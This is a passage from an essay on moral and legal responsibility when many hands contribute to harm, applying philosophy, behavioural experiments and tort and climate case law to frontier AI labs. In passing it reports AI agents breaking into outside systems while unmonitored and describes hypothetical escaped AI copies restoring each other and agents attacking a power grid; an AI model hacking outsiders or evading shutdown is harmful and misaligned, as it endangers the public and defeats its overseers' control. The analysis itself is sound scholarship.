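One excuse is that someone else would have done the same thing anyway, which Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls "the excuse from alternative cause". It is more often true in organisations than in private life, because organisations can usually find another person to do the job. But if it clears one person, each of the possible replacements can use it too, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. This stops a whole department from clearing itself one member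 at a time, but it is too broad as a general test. It would make lab B a cause of the blackout even if its agents reached the grid five minutes after lab A's had shut it down.

Thompson is more sympathetic to people who say that their replacement would have done worse. He considers Kurt Gerstein, an SS officer who stayed in his post to keep someone else from taking it and doing more harm. Gerstein's reasoning is the individual version of Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, and both depend on whether whoever stays does less harm than a replacement would.

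Whom we find responsible also depends on how we describe the outcome. We may find nobody whose conduct was necessary for the environmental damage from an oil spill, but several people who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Thompson's approach would have been to ask which people left the model unmonitored, what they knew and what else they could have done.

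Those people also could not escape blame by saying that they had not foreseen this particular break-in. Thompson holds executives responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish quickly. He is similarly suspicious of the excuse "I had no choice", which usually means that the speaker did not choose the range of options. A captain in a storm who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship still chooses between the two. A lab head who feels locked in a race may have no safe option that is also profitable, but can still decide how much to spend on safety.

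### Putting someone in charge of the structure

Thompson accepts that even a thorough search for responsible individuals will often fall short, because the harm may be far greater than they could reasonably answer for, even after every mistake has been assigned to somebody. His remedy is to make named people responsible for how the organisation works in future, though he sees the irony of solving the problem of many hands by adding more hands. These overseers would monitor the organisation's structure and change it or recommend changes. If they neglected this, we would know whom to blame for the next disaster.

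Overseers still need to know what individuals did. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and one of its chairs explained that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". Thompson argues that its report therefore noted that "information was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it, so anyone trying to redesign the government's procedures could not tell which jobs to change.

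Thompson wants overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, but these requirements conflict. People learn how an organisation really works by spending years inside it and making friends there. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026, with access like an employee's, would learn much more than an outside inspector, but they could also come to depend on the goodwill of the staff they evaluate. Under his scheme, somebody must also have the power to act on what the evaluators find, which METR lacked when it reviewed Anthropic.

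### Many hands in software

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996). She worried that society was losing the habit of holding anyone accountable for harms that computers helped to cause. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several cancer patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and killed some of them. The manufacturer had reused software from earlier machines, where hardware locks had hidden the software's faults. At first it denied that the Therac-25 could overdose anyone. A physicist at a Texas hospital and the machine's operator eventually worked out how to reproduce the fault.

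Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* recounts four barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum identified. One is the problem of many hands, and another is the habit of treating "bugs" as inevitable, when some come from careless work. The other two are that people use the computer as a scapegoat and that software companies claim ownership of their products while denying liability for them.

Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, revisited the barriers for machine learning, with Nissenbaum as one of the co-authors. They describe four levels at which many hands can be involved, which an invented attack on a power grid by lab A's agents can illustrate:

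- Nobody in the company is responsible for every decision. One manager approved the training, another approved the test, and neither saw the whole plan.
- Different groups write different parts. One team trained the model, another built the test environment, and an outside contractor supplied some of its code.
- Software depends on other software. The agents escaped through a flaw in a network program that volunteers maintain.
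- Hardware contributes too. The grid's old control equipment should have shut down safely when it received strange commands, but it didn't.

An investigator might face all four at once. Machine learning involves more people, because separate groups may choose the task, collect the data, select the model and monitor it after release. An error at an early stage can grow at later ones. Companies also build on other companies' models, which are the work of many people too. Cooper and colleagues call this a "recursive turn" in the problem, but they think engineers can solve the technical problem of tracing such harms. If they are right, a lab that says nobody could know where a failure began may have kept poor records.

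The scapegoat barrier is harder to avoid now that AI agents carry out long tasks on their own. Cooper and colleagues repeat Nissenbaum's comparison between blaming a computer for a death and blaming a bullet. An agent that plans its own attack is less like a bullet, but people still trained it, gave it tools and decided how closely to watch it.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sets out when it is appropriate to give people a responsibility as part of their job. The responsibility should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. The paper's example of a conflict is an engineer who must deliver a product on time and make sure it is safe. Many researchers at frontier labs are presumably in that position during a race. By this standard, the managers who set the deadline share responsibility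 for what the engineer leaves out.

The philosophers van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart define the problem more strictly. In their definition, it arises only when we can reasonably hold a collective responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any individual in it responsible, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. Closer investigation would often solve Thompson's version of the problem, but it would not solve this one, as with the formal responsibility gaps between factories that pollute the same river.

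Their book, which includes chapters by other philosophers, considers how to prevent such gaps. In a procedural approach, the people on a project use a method they all accept as fair to decide who will look after which risk. Another approach treats responsibility as a virtue and asks organisations to encourage people who notice and act on problems outside their strict duties. A procedure works only for risks that somebody has thought of, so a lab would also need people with this virtue to catch the others. But it can't count on having them if those who raise awkward questions tend to leave.

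### Hands within a lab and between labs

The two kinds of many hands make each other worse. Suppose a researcher is considering resigning. Her resignation reduces the risk through her employer only if it changes what the lab does and that change reduces the total risk. If either condition fails, she can say that staying made no difference by this route. A lab can make this excuse only if the second condition fails, so the excuse is easier for an employee to make.

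A hypothetical example shows how small her influence might be. If five labs each pose an independent 10 percent risk of catastrophe, one lab's exit lowers the total risk by 6.6 percentage points. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that her resignation leads her lab to stop, it lowers the risk by 0.00066 percentage points on average. For a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people, that reduction is equivalent to saving about 52,000 lives. The figure falls to zero if the other labs are certain to cause the catastrophe anyway.

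The calculation covers only what she can achieve through her own lab. She might also influence other labs, journalists or legislators directly, and might persuade colleagues to leave with her. If she joined a rival, some of the benefit would disappear.

We may also be unable to assign blame when responsibility is unclear both within each lab and among the labs. When nobody inside a lab is responsible, we can still condemn or sue the company. If the company then blames its rivals, there is no larger organisation to hold responsible, and Kutz's idea that people answer for projects they join doesn't easily cover rivals who share no project. Van de Poel and colleagues' definition of the problem of many hands doesn't fit either, because it presupposes a collective that we can reasonably hold responsible. A catastrophe to which five labs contributed could leave us with neither a responsible person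 nor a responsible group.

Thompson's remedy is also harder to apply between labs. A lab's board can appoint an overseer for its own structure, but only a government or a body the labs set up together could appoint one for the whole industry. An overseer inside each lab might find nothing wrong, even if the danger came from the labs pushing one another to move faster.

### Joseph Rotblat, 1944

Some people do leave, as the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat did. He worked on the atomic bomb in Britain and then, from early 1944, at Los Alamos. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he explained that he had joined because he feared Germany would build a bomb, and thought the only way to stop Hitler using it was for the Allies to have one too. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, he no longer had a reason to be there and asked to leave.

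Rotblat also recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. This account comes from Rotblat's memory some forty years later, but the main reason he gave doesn't depend on it.

Rotblat had worked on the bomb only because Germany might build one, and he stopped when Germany did. He therefore passed Pinkert's test of whether people would hold back if others did. Most of his colleagues knew or could have guessed that Germany was nearly beaten, but they stayed. Rotblat thought some were curious whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. AI labs that say they are racing only because of a rival may likewise find new reasons to continue by the time the rival drops out.

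His departure had little visible effect on the bomb. The project employed more than 100,000 people, and the first test took place in July 1945, less than seven months after he left. His example could not influence his colleagues either. Security officers suspected him of planning to help the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to discuss his real reasons for leaving, so his colleagues heard only that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

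Joseph Rotblat had more influence after he left Los Alamos. He helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them. Having left Los Alamos probably gave him some authority there, but nobody can say how much of Pugwash's influence came from that.

### Jacob Coxon, 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, publicly resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote on X that "Neither company is acting responsibly". According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, the post had more than 125 million views.

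Coxon describes reasoning at Anthropic that comes close to the replacement excuse. He wrote that its staff understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly" and so think they have to build the technology themselves despite the danger (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*). On his account, they claim to do good because others would do it worse. Coxon objects that such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*). His objection doesn't depend on Anthropic being as careless as its rivals, because even the most careful company in the industry could have no right to take that gamble for everyone.

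Coxon's evidence is mixed. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he feared that people might later "skip steps in the oversight process" under the pressure to win. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he had limited experience of how it behaves under pressure. He left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he gave up money to go and had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation.

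Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right that people at the company believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade and admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Although they agreed about the danger, Coxon left the company and Hubinger stayed. Hubinger added that current models are not an extinction threat, and Coxon agrees.

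The effect of the resignation is hard to separate from other events. Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier within a few days of it, and the heads of other labs endorsed a slower pace. But OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August, and both it and Anthropic were dealing with break-ins by their own models. Anthropic's delay in November fell well short of Coxon's suggested temporary ban on improving models. Coxon's post may have made the delay easier for Amodei to justify to his staff, or it may have made no difference.

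Some critics thought Coxon had achieved nothing. The Indian Express article *'Gambling with our lives'* quotes one who complained that he had offered no solutions when he had people's attention. That was unfair, because he called in interviews for labs to coordinate. Still, resigning did not undo the pretraining work he had already done for two of the labs in the race. His knowledge went with him from one company to the other, as happens whenever labs hire each other's staff.

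Coxon's language also shows how easily people lose sight of human decisions. According to IBTimes Australia, he said that OpenAI's agents had hacked outsiders "entirely of their own accord". He meant it as a warning about the agents, but people at OpenAI had left the model unmonitored.

### Experiments on sharing a harmful choice

Two resignations can't show how common the replacement excuse is or what weakens it, but economists and psychologists have studied both questions in experiments with volunteers. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered participants money if they agreed to have a mouse killed. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, and eight mice died if at least one member agreed. A significantly larger share agreed in the groups.

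This is overdetermination, because one selfish choice is enough to kill the mice and others may make the same one. If each of the other seven agrees with probability one half, the chance that all seven refuse is 1 in 128, and only then would a refusal save the eight mice. Refusing therefore saves one sixteenth of a mouse on average, compared with a whole mouse for someone deciding alone. A participant who counted only expected deaths would have much less reason to refuse in the group, so the result doesn't prove that people were fooling themselves. Falk and colleagues found that the difference was largely explained by participants' beliefs about being pivotal, meaning that their own choice decides the outcome. They got the same result with donations to charity in place of mice, and the effect grew when participants made the choice a second time.

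People also become more selfish in groups when each of them could prevent the harm. In Dana, Weber and Kuang's *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), students could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. When students decided alone, 26 percent took the $6. When they decided in pairs, and either could guarantee the fair result by choosing it, 65 percent made the selfish choice. Perhaps each hoped that the other would choose fairly, or felt that the blame would be shared. Each version had only about 20 decision-makers, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

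Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, tested whether people use the replacement excuse. They compared cases where a selfish option disappeared if a participant turned it down with cases where another participant could then take it. When no social norm condemned the selfish act, people were more inclined to choose it if someone else could do so instead. When a norm classed the act as immoral, they did not use the excuse.

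This may mean that establishing a norm would work better than appealing to a lab's conscience. If AI staff came to see training a model without adequate safeguards as simply wrong, a rival's readiness to do it might matter less to them. But the experiment compares situations where a norm already exists with situations where it doesn't, so it doesn't show how to create one in an industry that pays its members to ignore it.

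### How other people assign the blame

A lab might care more about its reputation than its conscience. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether people can escape punishment by delegating. One player could split 20 points equally among four players, give himself and a second player 9 each and the other two 1 each, or leave the decision to the second player. If the second player then chose the unfair split, the two who lost out mostly punished the second player. This supports Thompson's suspicion of organisations in which a senior person can leave the unpleasant decision to someone else, although in the experiment both the delegator and the delegate gained from the unfair split.

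Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, studied how observers divide responsibility among members of a team. Participants judged players in team challenges with different rules about which players had to succeed. The judgments depended on how close each player came to being pivotal, roughly as Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility predicts. They also depended on how critical the player had seemed, meaning how much the team appeared to need that player before anyone acted.

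A lab in a crowded field might therefore attract less blame than one people thought indispensable. It would then fear less for its reputation just when many labs are taking the same risk. But a game that a team wins or loses is very different from a catastrophe after which the public wants to punish someone. The participants also judged responsibility, which is not quite the same as whether someone acted wrongly.

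People can shift blame onto AI. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants in total. In one game, people earned more by reporting higher die rolls. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but fewer than a fifth chose an honest setting when they could give a machine a general goal, such as making more money. This suggests that people hold themselves to a lower standard when they can set a goal and let a system choose the means, as lab staff increasingly do with AI agents.

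### From volunteers to AI labs

None of these experiments tested the people who build frontier models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) comes closer to their situation, and its title gives its main finding. But only unsafe players bear the risk in its game, so the result is more relevant to recklessness than to blame for harm to others.

Small-stakes experiments are a good way to test whether a single feature of a situation changes what people do. Researchers can give two similar groups the same choice, tell only one group that someone else will act if they refuse, and compare the results. They can't run that comparison on a company like OpenAI. The experiments are a much less reliable guide to how large the effect would be elsewhere. Most volunteers decide once, within an hour, about a few dollars or a mouse's life, and the experimenter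 prevents them from arguing with one another. A lab's managers may have years to decide, can consult lawyers and a board, and can call their rivals.

Danger can also change the effect. In an experiment by Darley and Latané (1968), students heard over an intercom what sounded like someone having a seizure. Among those who believed they alone could hear it, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening. Fischer and colleagues (2011) pooled studies of this kind with more than 7,700 participants and found that people were less likely to help when others were present, but that this effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. If that carried over to AI labs, sharing responsibility might affect staff who believed a catastrophe was close less than it affected the volunteers. But it may not carry over, because staff would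 have to imagine a disaster that may never happen, rather than respond to someone already in trouble.

In Bartling and Özdemir's study, the experimenters also guarantee that the other participant can take the selfish option. No lab has such a guarantee about its rivals, and no employee can be sure how colleagues will react to a resignation. If people behave more selfishly because they believe somebody will replace them, a lab that overestimates its rivals' determination will behave worse than the facts justify. That error might be common, since competitors that would prefer to stop have commercial reasons to keep quiet about it.

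Hubinger and Coxon both think that superintelligence could kill everyone, but they disagree about whether a decent person can help build it at the most careful lab. Their disagreement suggests that AI staff have no settled norm on this question. In Bartling and Özdemir's experiment, people used the replacement excuse when there was no norm to stop them.

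## How courts treat redundant and replaceable causes

When a defendant argues that a harm would have happened anyway, the court has to accept or reject the argument, whereas AI staff seem to have left it unsettled. American courts have been ruling on this argument since at least the 1890s. They usually reject it when a victim wants compensation and the other cause was also somebody's wrongdoing. They take it more seriously when a claimant asks for an order changing what a company does in future, because they then have to consider whether the order would do any good.

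### Two fires that merge

According to Jacob Anderson, sparks from a railway engine set fire to a bog beside his land in Minnesota in August 1918. The fire smouldered until 12 October, when it flared up and burned his property shortly before one of that day's great fires reached it. The railway blamed other fires of unknown origin, which it said were big enough to destroy the property by themselves. It relied on *Cook*, an 1898 decision in which Wisconsin's highest court held that a railway was not liable after its fire had merged with one of unknown origin.

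In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, S.P. & S.S.M.R. Co* (1920), the Minnesota Supreme Court refused to adopt that doctrine and upheld the jury's award. It added that if the engines of two railway companies set fires that unite, the companies are jointly and severally liable, even if either fire alone would have caused the damage. The victim can then collect the full sum from either company, but cannot collect it twice. The railway also blamed a drought and a wind that reached 76 miles an hour. The court replied that neither could have burned the property without a fire, and that the railway was bound to know that fires spread in a drought. A lab that released a dangerous model and then blamed its race with other labs could expect a similar reply.

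Seven years later, in *Kingston v. Chicago & N. W. Ry. Co.* (1927), the Wisconsin Supreme Court declined to apply *Cook* to a locomotive fire that had merged with a fire of unknown origin 940 feet from the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed the property, and the court held the railway liable for the whole loss. It reasoned that if each of two wrongdoers could use the other's wrong as a defense, both would escape liability at the expense of an innocent person. The same problem arises if each of five labs can excuse itself by pointing to the other four.

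The court accepted that a wrongdoer might escape liability if the other fire had a natural cause, such as lightning, or was so much larger that it overwhelmed the wrongdoer's fire, but the railway would have had to prove this. The exception for natural causes would not help a frontier lab, since people run all its rivals. A small developer whose model played a minor part in a disaster might have more success arguing that the other causes were much larger.

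The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements, which courts often follow. Its *Restatement of the Law Torts*, a draft from the early 2000s, keeps the but-for test as the standard definition of a cause but adds a rule for cases where several causes were each sufficient to produce the harm. Under that rule, section 27, an act counts as a cause if it would have passed the but-for test had the other acts not occurred (quoted in Robertson 2009, *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*).

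An official comment extends this to an act that needed help from others, provided it was a necessary part of some set of causes sufficient for the harm. This is very close to the NESS test, and it covers threshold harms. Robertson applies it to *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a 1904 New York case about 26 mills that each put a tiny amount of pollution into a creek and together made it stinking and useless. The judge held the mills liable by treating them as if they had acted together, because each knew what the others were doing and what the result would be. If it took pollution from 20 mills to ruin the creek, the comment makes this fiction unnecessary, since each mill completes a sufficient set with any 19 others. The judge's reasoning is still relevant to AI labs, because lab leaders who publicly predict that their rivals will continue are in much the same position as the mill owners.

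Robertson thinks the comment counts too many people as causes. He imagines eight people who carelessly lean on a parked car until it rolls off a mountain. Seven of them each supply 33 percent of the force needed, and the eighth, Harriet, supplies 1 percent. Her push and those of any three others add up to exactly the force needed, so she counts as a cause, though Robertson believes nobody would hold her responsible. The Restatement's drafters also wanted to spare people like Harriet, but did so by exempting trivial contributors from liability. When Robertson wrote, he had found no court that used the causal-set approach.

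Courts treat redundant and replaceable causes as an exception. In *Doull v. Foster*, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2021) adopted the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes, and dropped the vaguer question of whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor". According to the Massachusetts Bar Association (2021), jurors need not apply the but-for test when two sufficient causes operate at once, as when two fires converge on a building. The state's model jury instructions, in *Premises Liability* (2024), include separate wording on such causes for judges to use "for the rare case".

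Kohn's *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes* suggests that few modern courts use the merged-fire rule because investigators rarely find that two causes were simultaneous. Investigators could probably tell from computer logs whose agents reached a power grid first, even if the others arrived only minutes later. Lawsuits over AI may therefore involve preemption more often than overdetermination.

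### A rival that would have done the same

Sebok (2024), in *Damages*, sets out draft rules from the American Law Institute on what a wrongdoer owes when something else would have done the same damage.

| | The other cause is also a wrong | The other cause is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Both happen at once | Each wrongdoer can be liable | The Institute takes no position |
| The other cause comes later | The earlier wrongdoer pays for the whole loss and the later one pays nothing | The wrongdoer pays only for losses up to the later event |

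Suppose lab A's agents black out a city on Monday and lab B's agents launch an identical attack on Tuesday. The blackout lasts ten days and costs $1 billion a day. On Parfit's comparative measure, A did only $1 billion of harm, the cost of one day. Under the draft rules, A owes $10 billion and B owes nothing. If a solar storm had struck the grid on Tuesday instead, A would owe only $1 billion.

Sebok can't see why a second wrongdoer should make so much difference. In his example, someone wrongfully ends the career of a basketball player with five years and $5 million left on his contract. A year later, before the trial, a careless doctor does something that would have ended the player's career anyway. The first wrongdoer owes $5 million, but would have owed only $1 million if the later cause had been natural. One answer is that if the first wrongdoer paid for only one year and the doctor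 paid nothing, the player would lose $4 million because two people had wronged him rather than one.

In the blackout example, B's attack did happen, but a lab that makes the replacement excuse usually points to something a rival would have done but never did. Under a comment in the draft rules, such hypothetical events are no reason to cut off damages for losses that really occurred. So a court would probably give the excuse even less weight if the rival was merely close behind than if it attacked a day later.

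A lab would do better to argue that the disaster would have happened even if nobody had done anything wrong, because courts often refuse to make a wrongdoer pay damages in that situation. But a reckless lab would have to prove that a careful rival would have caused the same catastrophe, which amounts to arguing that nobody could build such systems safely.

Kohn worries about courts excusing wrongdoers too readily when the other cause is innocent. She imagines a nursing home that fails to give its staff protective equipment, so that they expose a resident to a fatal virus. At the same time, a second resident, whose brain injury prevents her from understanding the danger, exposes the same person. The home could then escape liability by pointing to the second resident, who had done nothing wrong.

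A lab also cannot prove that it was careful simply by showing that its rivals behaved the same way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather warning. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court still held the owners liable. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

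### Failures that hide each other

The law is least settled when two people each fail to prevent a harm. In *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928), which Robertson discusses, a company in Alabama rented out a car with no brakes, and the driver hit someone without trying to brake. The court's reasoning cleared both the company and the driver, because working brakes would have made no difference when the driver didn't use them, and pressing the pedal would have made no difference when the car had no brakes.

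The legal scholar William Prosser thought this badly wrong and proposed that the company and the driver should each pay for having destroyed the victim's claim against the other. If the company had supplied working brakes, the driver's failure to use them would have been a but-for cause, and the victim could have sued him successfully. Robertson finds little support for this proposal among academics and even less in the courts.

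Sartorio's two workers, who each fail to press a button, are in the same position as the company and the driver. So are two labs that each decline to shut down their own copy of an escaped AI system when either copy can restore the other. On Prosser's view, each lab would owe the victims the damages they could have recovered from the other lab if the first had shut down its copy. A court would not have to decide whether either failure caused the harm, but it would have to treat the lost chance to sue as the injury.

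### When nobody can tell whose act it was

So far we have assumed that investigators know what each defendant did. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired shotguns toward a third, and a pellet that could have come from either gun hit him in the eye. The Supreme Court of California required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his, and since neither could, it held both liable.

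Under the American Law Institute's draft, the burden of proof shifts in this way only if the victim sues everyone who exposed him to the risk. Suppose terrorists used one of six developers' models to plan an attack, and nobody can tell which one. If the court had no jurisdiction over one of the developers, perhaps because it was abroad, the burden might not shift to the other five.

The same court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage, and Sindell later developed tumours. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she couldn't find out which of them had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay its market share of the damages unless it proved that it had not made the pills. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the court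 settled that no company had to cover the shares of those that were missing.

Suppose criminals use a chatbot to write malware that destroys a hospital's records, causing a $100 million loss. Nobody knows whose chatbot it was. Lab A has 50 percent of the market, lab B has 30 percent, and the hospital cannot sue the developers with the remaining 20 percent. A pays $50 million, B pays $30 million, and the hospital bears the last $20 million.

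This is fair only if the products are equally dangerous. DES roughly met that condition because companies made it to the same formula, but language models differ. If B's chatbot complied with such requests five times as often as anyone else's, its share of the risk would be 150 parts in 220, or 68 percent, and A's would be only 23 percent. A court could divide the damages that way, but it would need reliable tests of how the models behaved when the criminals used them.

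Market shares also work best when there are many victims. A company that sold half the pills would pay half of each woman's damages, so in total it would pay for about as much harm as its pills had caused. This averaging isn't possible with a single catastrophe, where a lab with half the market would pay for half the damage even though it had caused either all of it or none.

In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), New York's highest court accepted that consequence and held DES makers liable according to their share of the national market, even if they could prove that they had not sold the pills in question. In effect, the companies paid for the risk they had created. Market-share liability has not spread much since, and Robertson notes that the third Restatement's drafters wrote of its "declining significance".

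British judges applied a similar idea in an asbestos case, *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers had exposed workers to asbestos dust, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Doctors couldn't tell whose dust had caused the disease, so under the ordinary rule every employer would have escaped liability. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that an employer could be liable for materially increasing the risk. The judges recognised that an employer might pay for a disease it had not caused, but they thought it more unjust to leave the victims with nothing.

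In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords decided that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. An employer responsible for a quarter of the exposure would owe £50,000 on a £200,000 claim. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months, so the same employer now owes the full £200,000 and must recover what it can from the others. The choice of rule matters most when some defendants are bankrupt, because the victim bears that loss under *Barker* and the solvent employers bear it under the statute. After an AI disaster that bankrupted several labs, the choice could determine whether victims received most of their compensation or very little.

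### "Others will emit anyway"

Claimants in climate lawsuits often want to change what a government or company does next, and defendants reply that other people's emissions would make the change pointless. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Environmental Protection Agency had refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and argued that American cuts would achieve little while emissions from countries such as China and India were growing. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. American transport produced about 6 percent of the world's carbon dioxide, and the majority reasoned that reducing this would slow the global increase whatever happened elsewhere. That was enough to let Massachusetts sue, but the Court did not decide whether anyone had caused the harm.

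The Dutch Supreme Court was firmer in *Urgenda* (2019), when it upheld an order for the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The government had pointed out that the Dutch share of world emissions was tiny. The court held that each country is responsible for its own part and can't excuse itself by pointing to others that neglect theirs. It added that no reduction is negligible, because every tonne a country doesn't emit leaves more of the world's remaining carbon budget.

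That reasoning works because each tonne adds to the warming. It also applies to AI if each lab poses a separate risk, since removing one lab then lowers the total risk. It applies less well if the first powerful system determines everyone's fate and several labs are almost certain to be able to build one.

Cases about coal mines come closer to the replacement excuse. In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), a company wanted to open a mine in New South Wales and argued that if it couldn't, steelmakers would buy coal elsewhere. Judge Brian Preston found it wasn't certain that another mine would take its place. He also held that an unacceptable impact doesn't become acceptable because a hypothetical project might have the same impact. He refused the mine for other reasons too, including its effects on the landscape and the local community.

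Judges have also questioned the economics of the replacement argument. In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), US officials had assumed that if they didn't lease land in Wyoming for coal mining, other mines would replace all the coal. A federal appeals court found this irrational, since a smaller supply normally raises the price and so reduces the amount people burn. But the argument succeeded in Queensland, where in 2016 the Court of Appeal let stand a finding that a large coal mine would not increase global emissions, because power stations would otherwise burn coal from elsewhere.

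In July 2025 the International Court of Justice considered the problem in an advisory opinion, which does not bind states but carries great authority. It concluded that states must use their best efforts to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that fails to do so breaks its obligation, even if nobody can yet trace particular damage to it. An injured state can invoke the responsibility of each offending state separately, but to get compensation it must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and the damage. The opinion therefore leaves a state little room to argue that it did no wrong because the harm would have happened anyway.

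In *Milieudefensie v. Shell*, Shell's argument that competitors would replace it failed in the district court but succeeded on appeal. Milieudefensie, a Dutch environmental group, asked the courts to make Shell cut emissions by 45 percent from 2019 levels by 2030, including emissions from customers who burn its products. A district court in The Hague ordered the cut in 2021. The appeal court overturned the order on 12 November 2024. It accepted that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but found no agreed percentage that it could impose on one company for its customers' emissions.

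The appeal judges also doubted that the order would work. Shell sells a great deal of fuel that other companies produce, and it could meet the target by giving up some of that trade. Other traders would then sell the same fuel to the same customers, and emissions would stay the same. This reasoning applies to resale, and the judges did not find that leaving oil and gas in the ground would be equally ineffective.

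A similar distinction applies to AI labs. A lab that gives up a contract that a rival's existing model could fulfil is like Shell giving up resale. A lab that stops developing more capable models is more like a company that stops opening new oil and gas fields, because a rival would need time, chips and staff to take its place.

Both sides argued the case before the Dutch Supreme Court on 22 May 2026. According to Alliance News' *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026), Shell called a binding target ineffective and counter-productive, in effect claiming both that restraint changes nothing and that it makes things worse. A judgment is expected in the second or third quarter of 2027, according to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New lawsuit against Shell* (2026) reports that Milieudefensie has brought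 a second lawsuit, over Shell's plans to increase gas production. Shell will find it harder to argue there that other companies would replace any production it gave up.

### Lawsuits and laws about AI

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that they want an immediate order barring the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their current best. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, which is a harm to the health or comfort of the whole community.

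Because the groups sued five leading labs at once, none of the five can argue that the other four would carry on if the court granted the order. The labs could still point to Chinese developers and smaller American ones. The groups anticipate this kind of defence. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* quotes their statement that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable". The groups also face an obstacle unrelated to causation, because private claimants under this law must have lost money or property themselves.

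In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a finding that three companies were liable for public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier. The local governments that sued did not have to show whose paint was on which wall. But the lead was already in the houses, whereas the non-profit groups are asking a court to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened.

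Florida's attorney general has sued only one lab. In September he asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending when the non-profit groups sued. OpenAI replied in the press that policy should apply to "the entire AI industry – not just one company", but this was not a legal defence. If OpenAI argued in court that an order against it alone would be useless, the judge would have to choose between the reasoning of *Massachusetts v. EPA*, under which a partial reduction is worthwhile, and that of the Hague appeal court.

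California law bars defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The non-profit groups rely on this law, but a lab can still present evidence about causation and about the fault of others, including rival labs.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large labs to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model can therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the act without being necessary for the harm. The definition excludes information available in much the same form from a public source "other than a foundation model", so a lab can argue that a textbook would have provided the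 same information, but can't make that argument about a rival's model. The act doesn't give victims a right to sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

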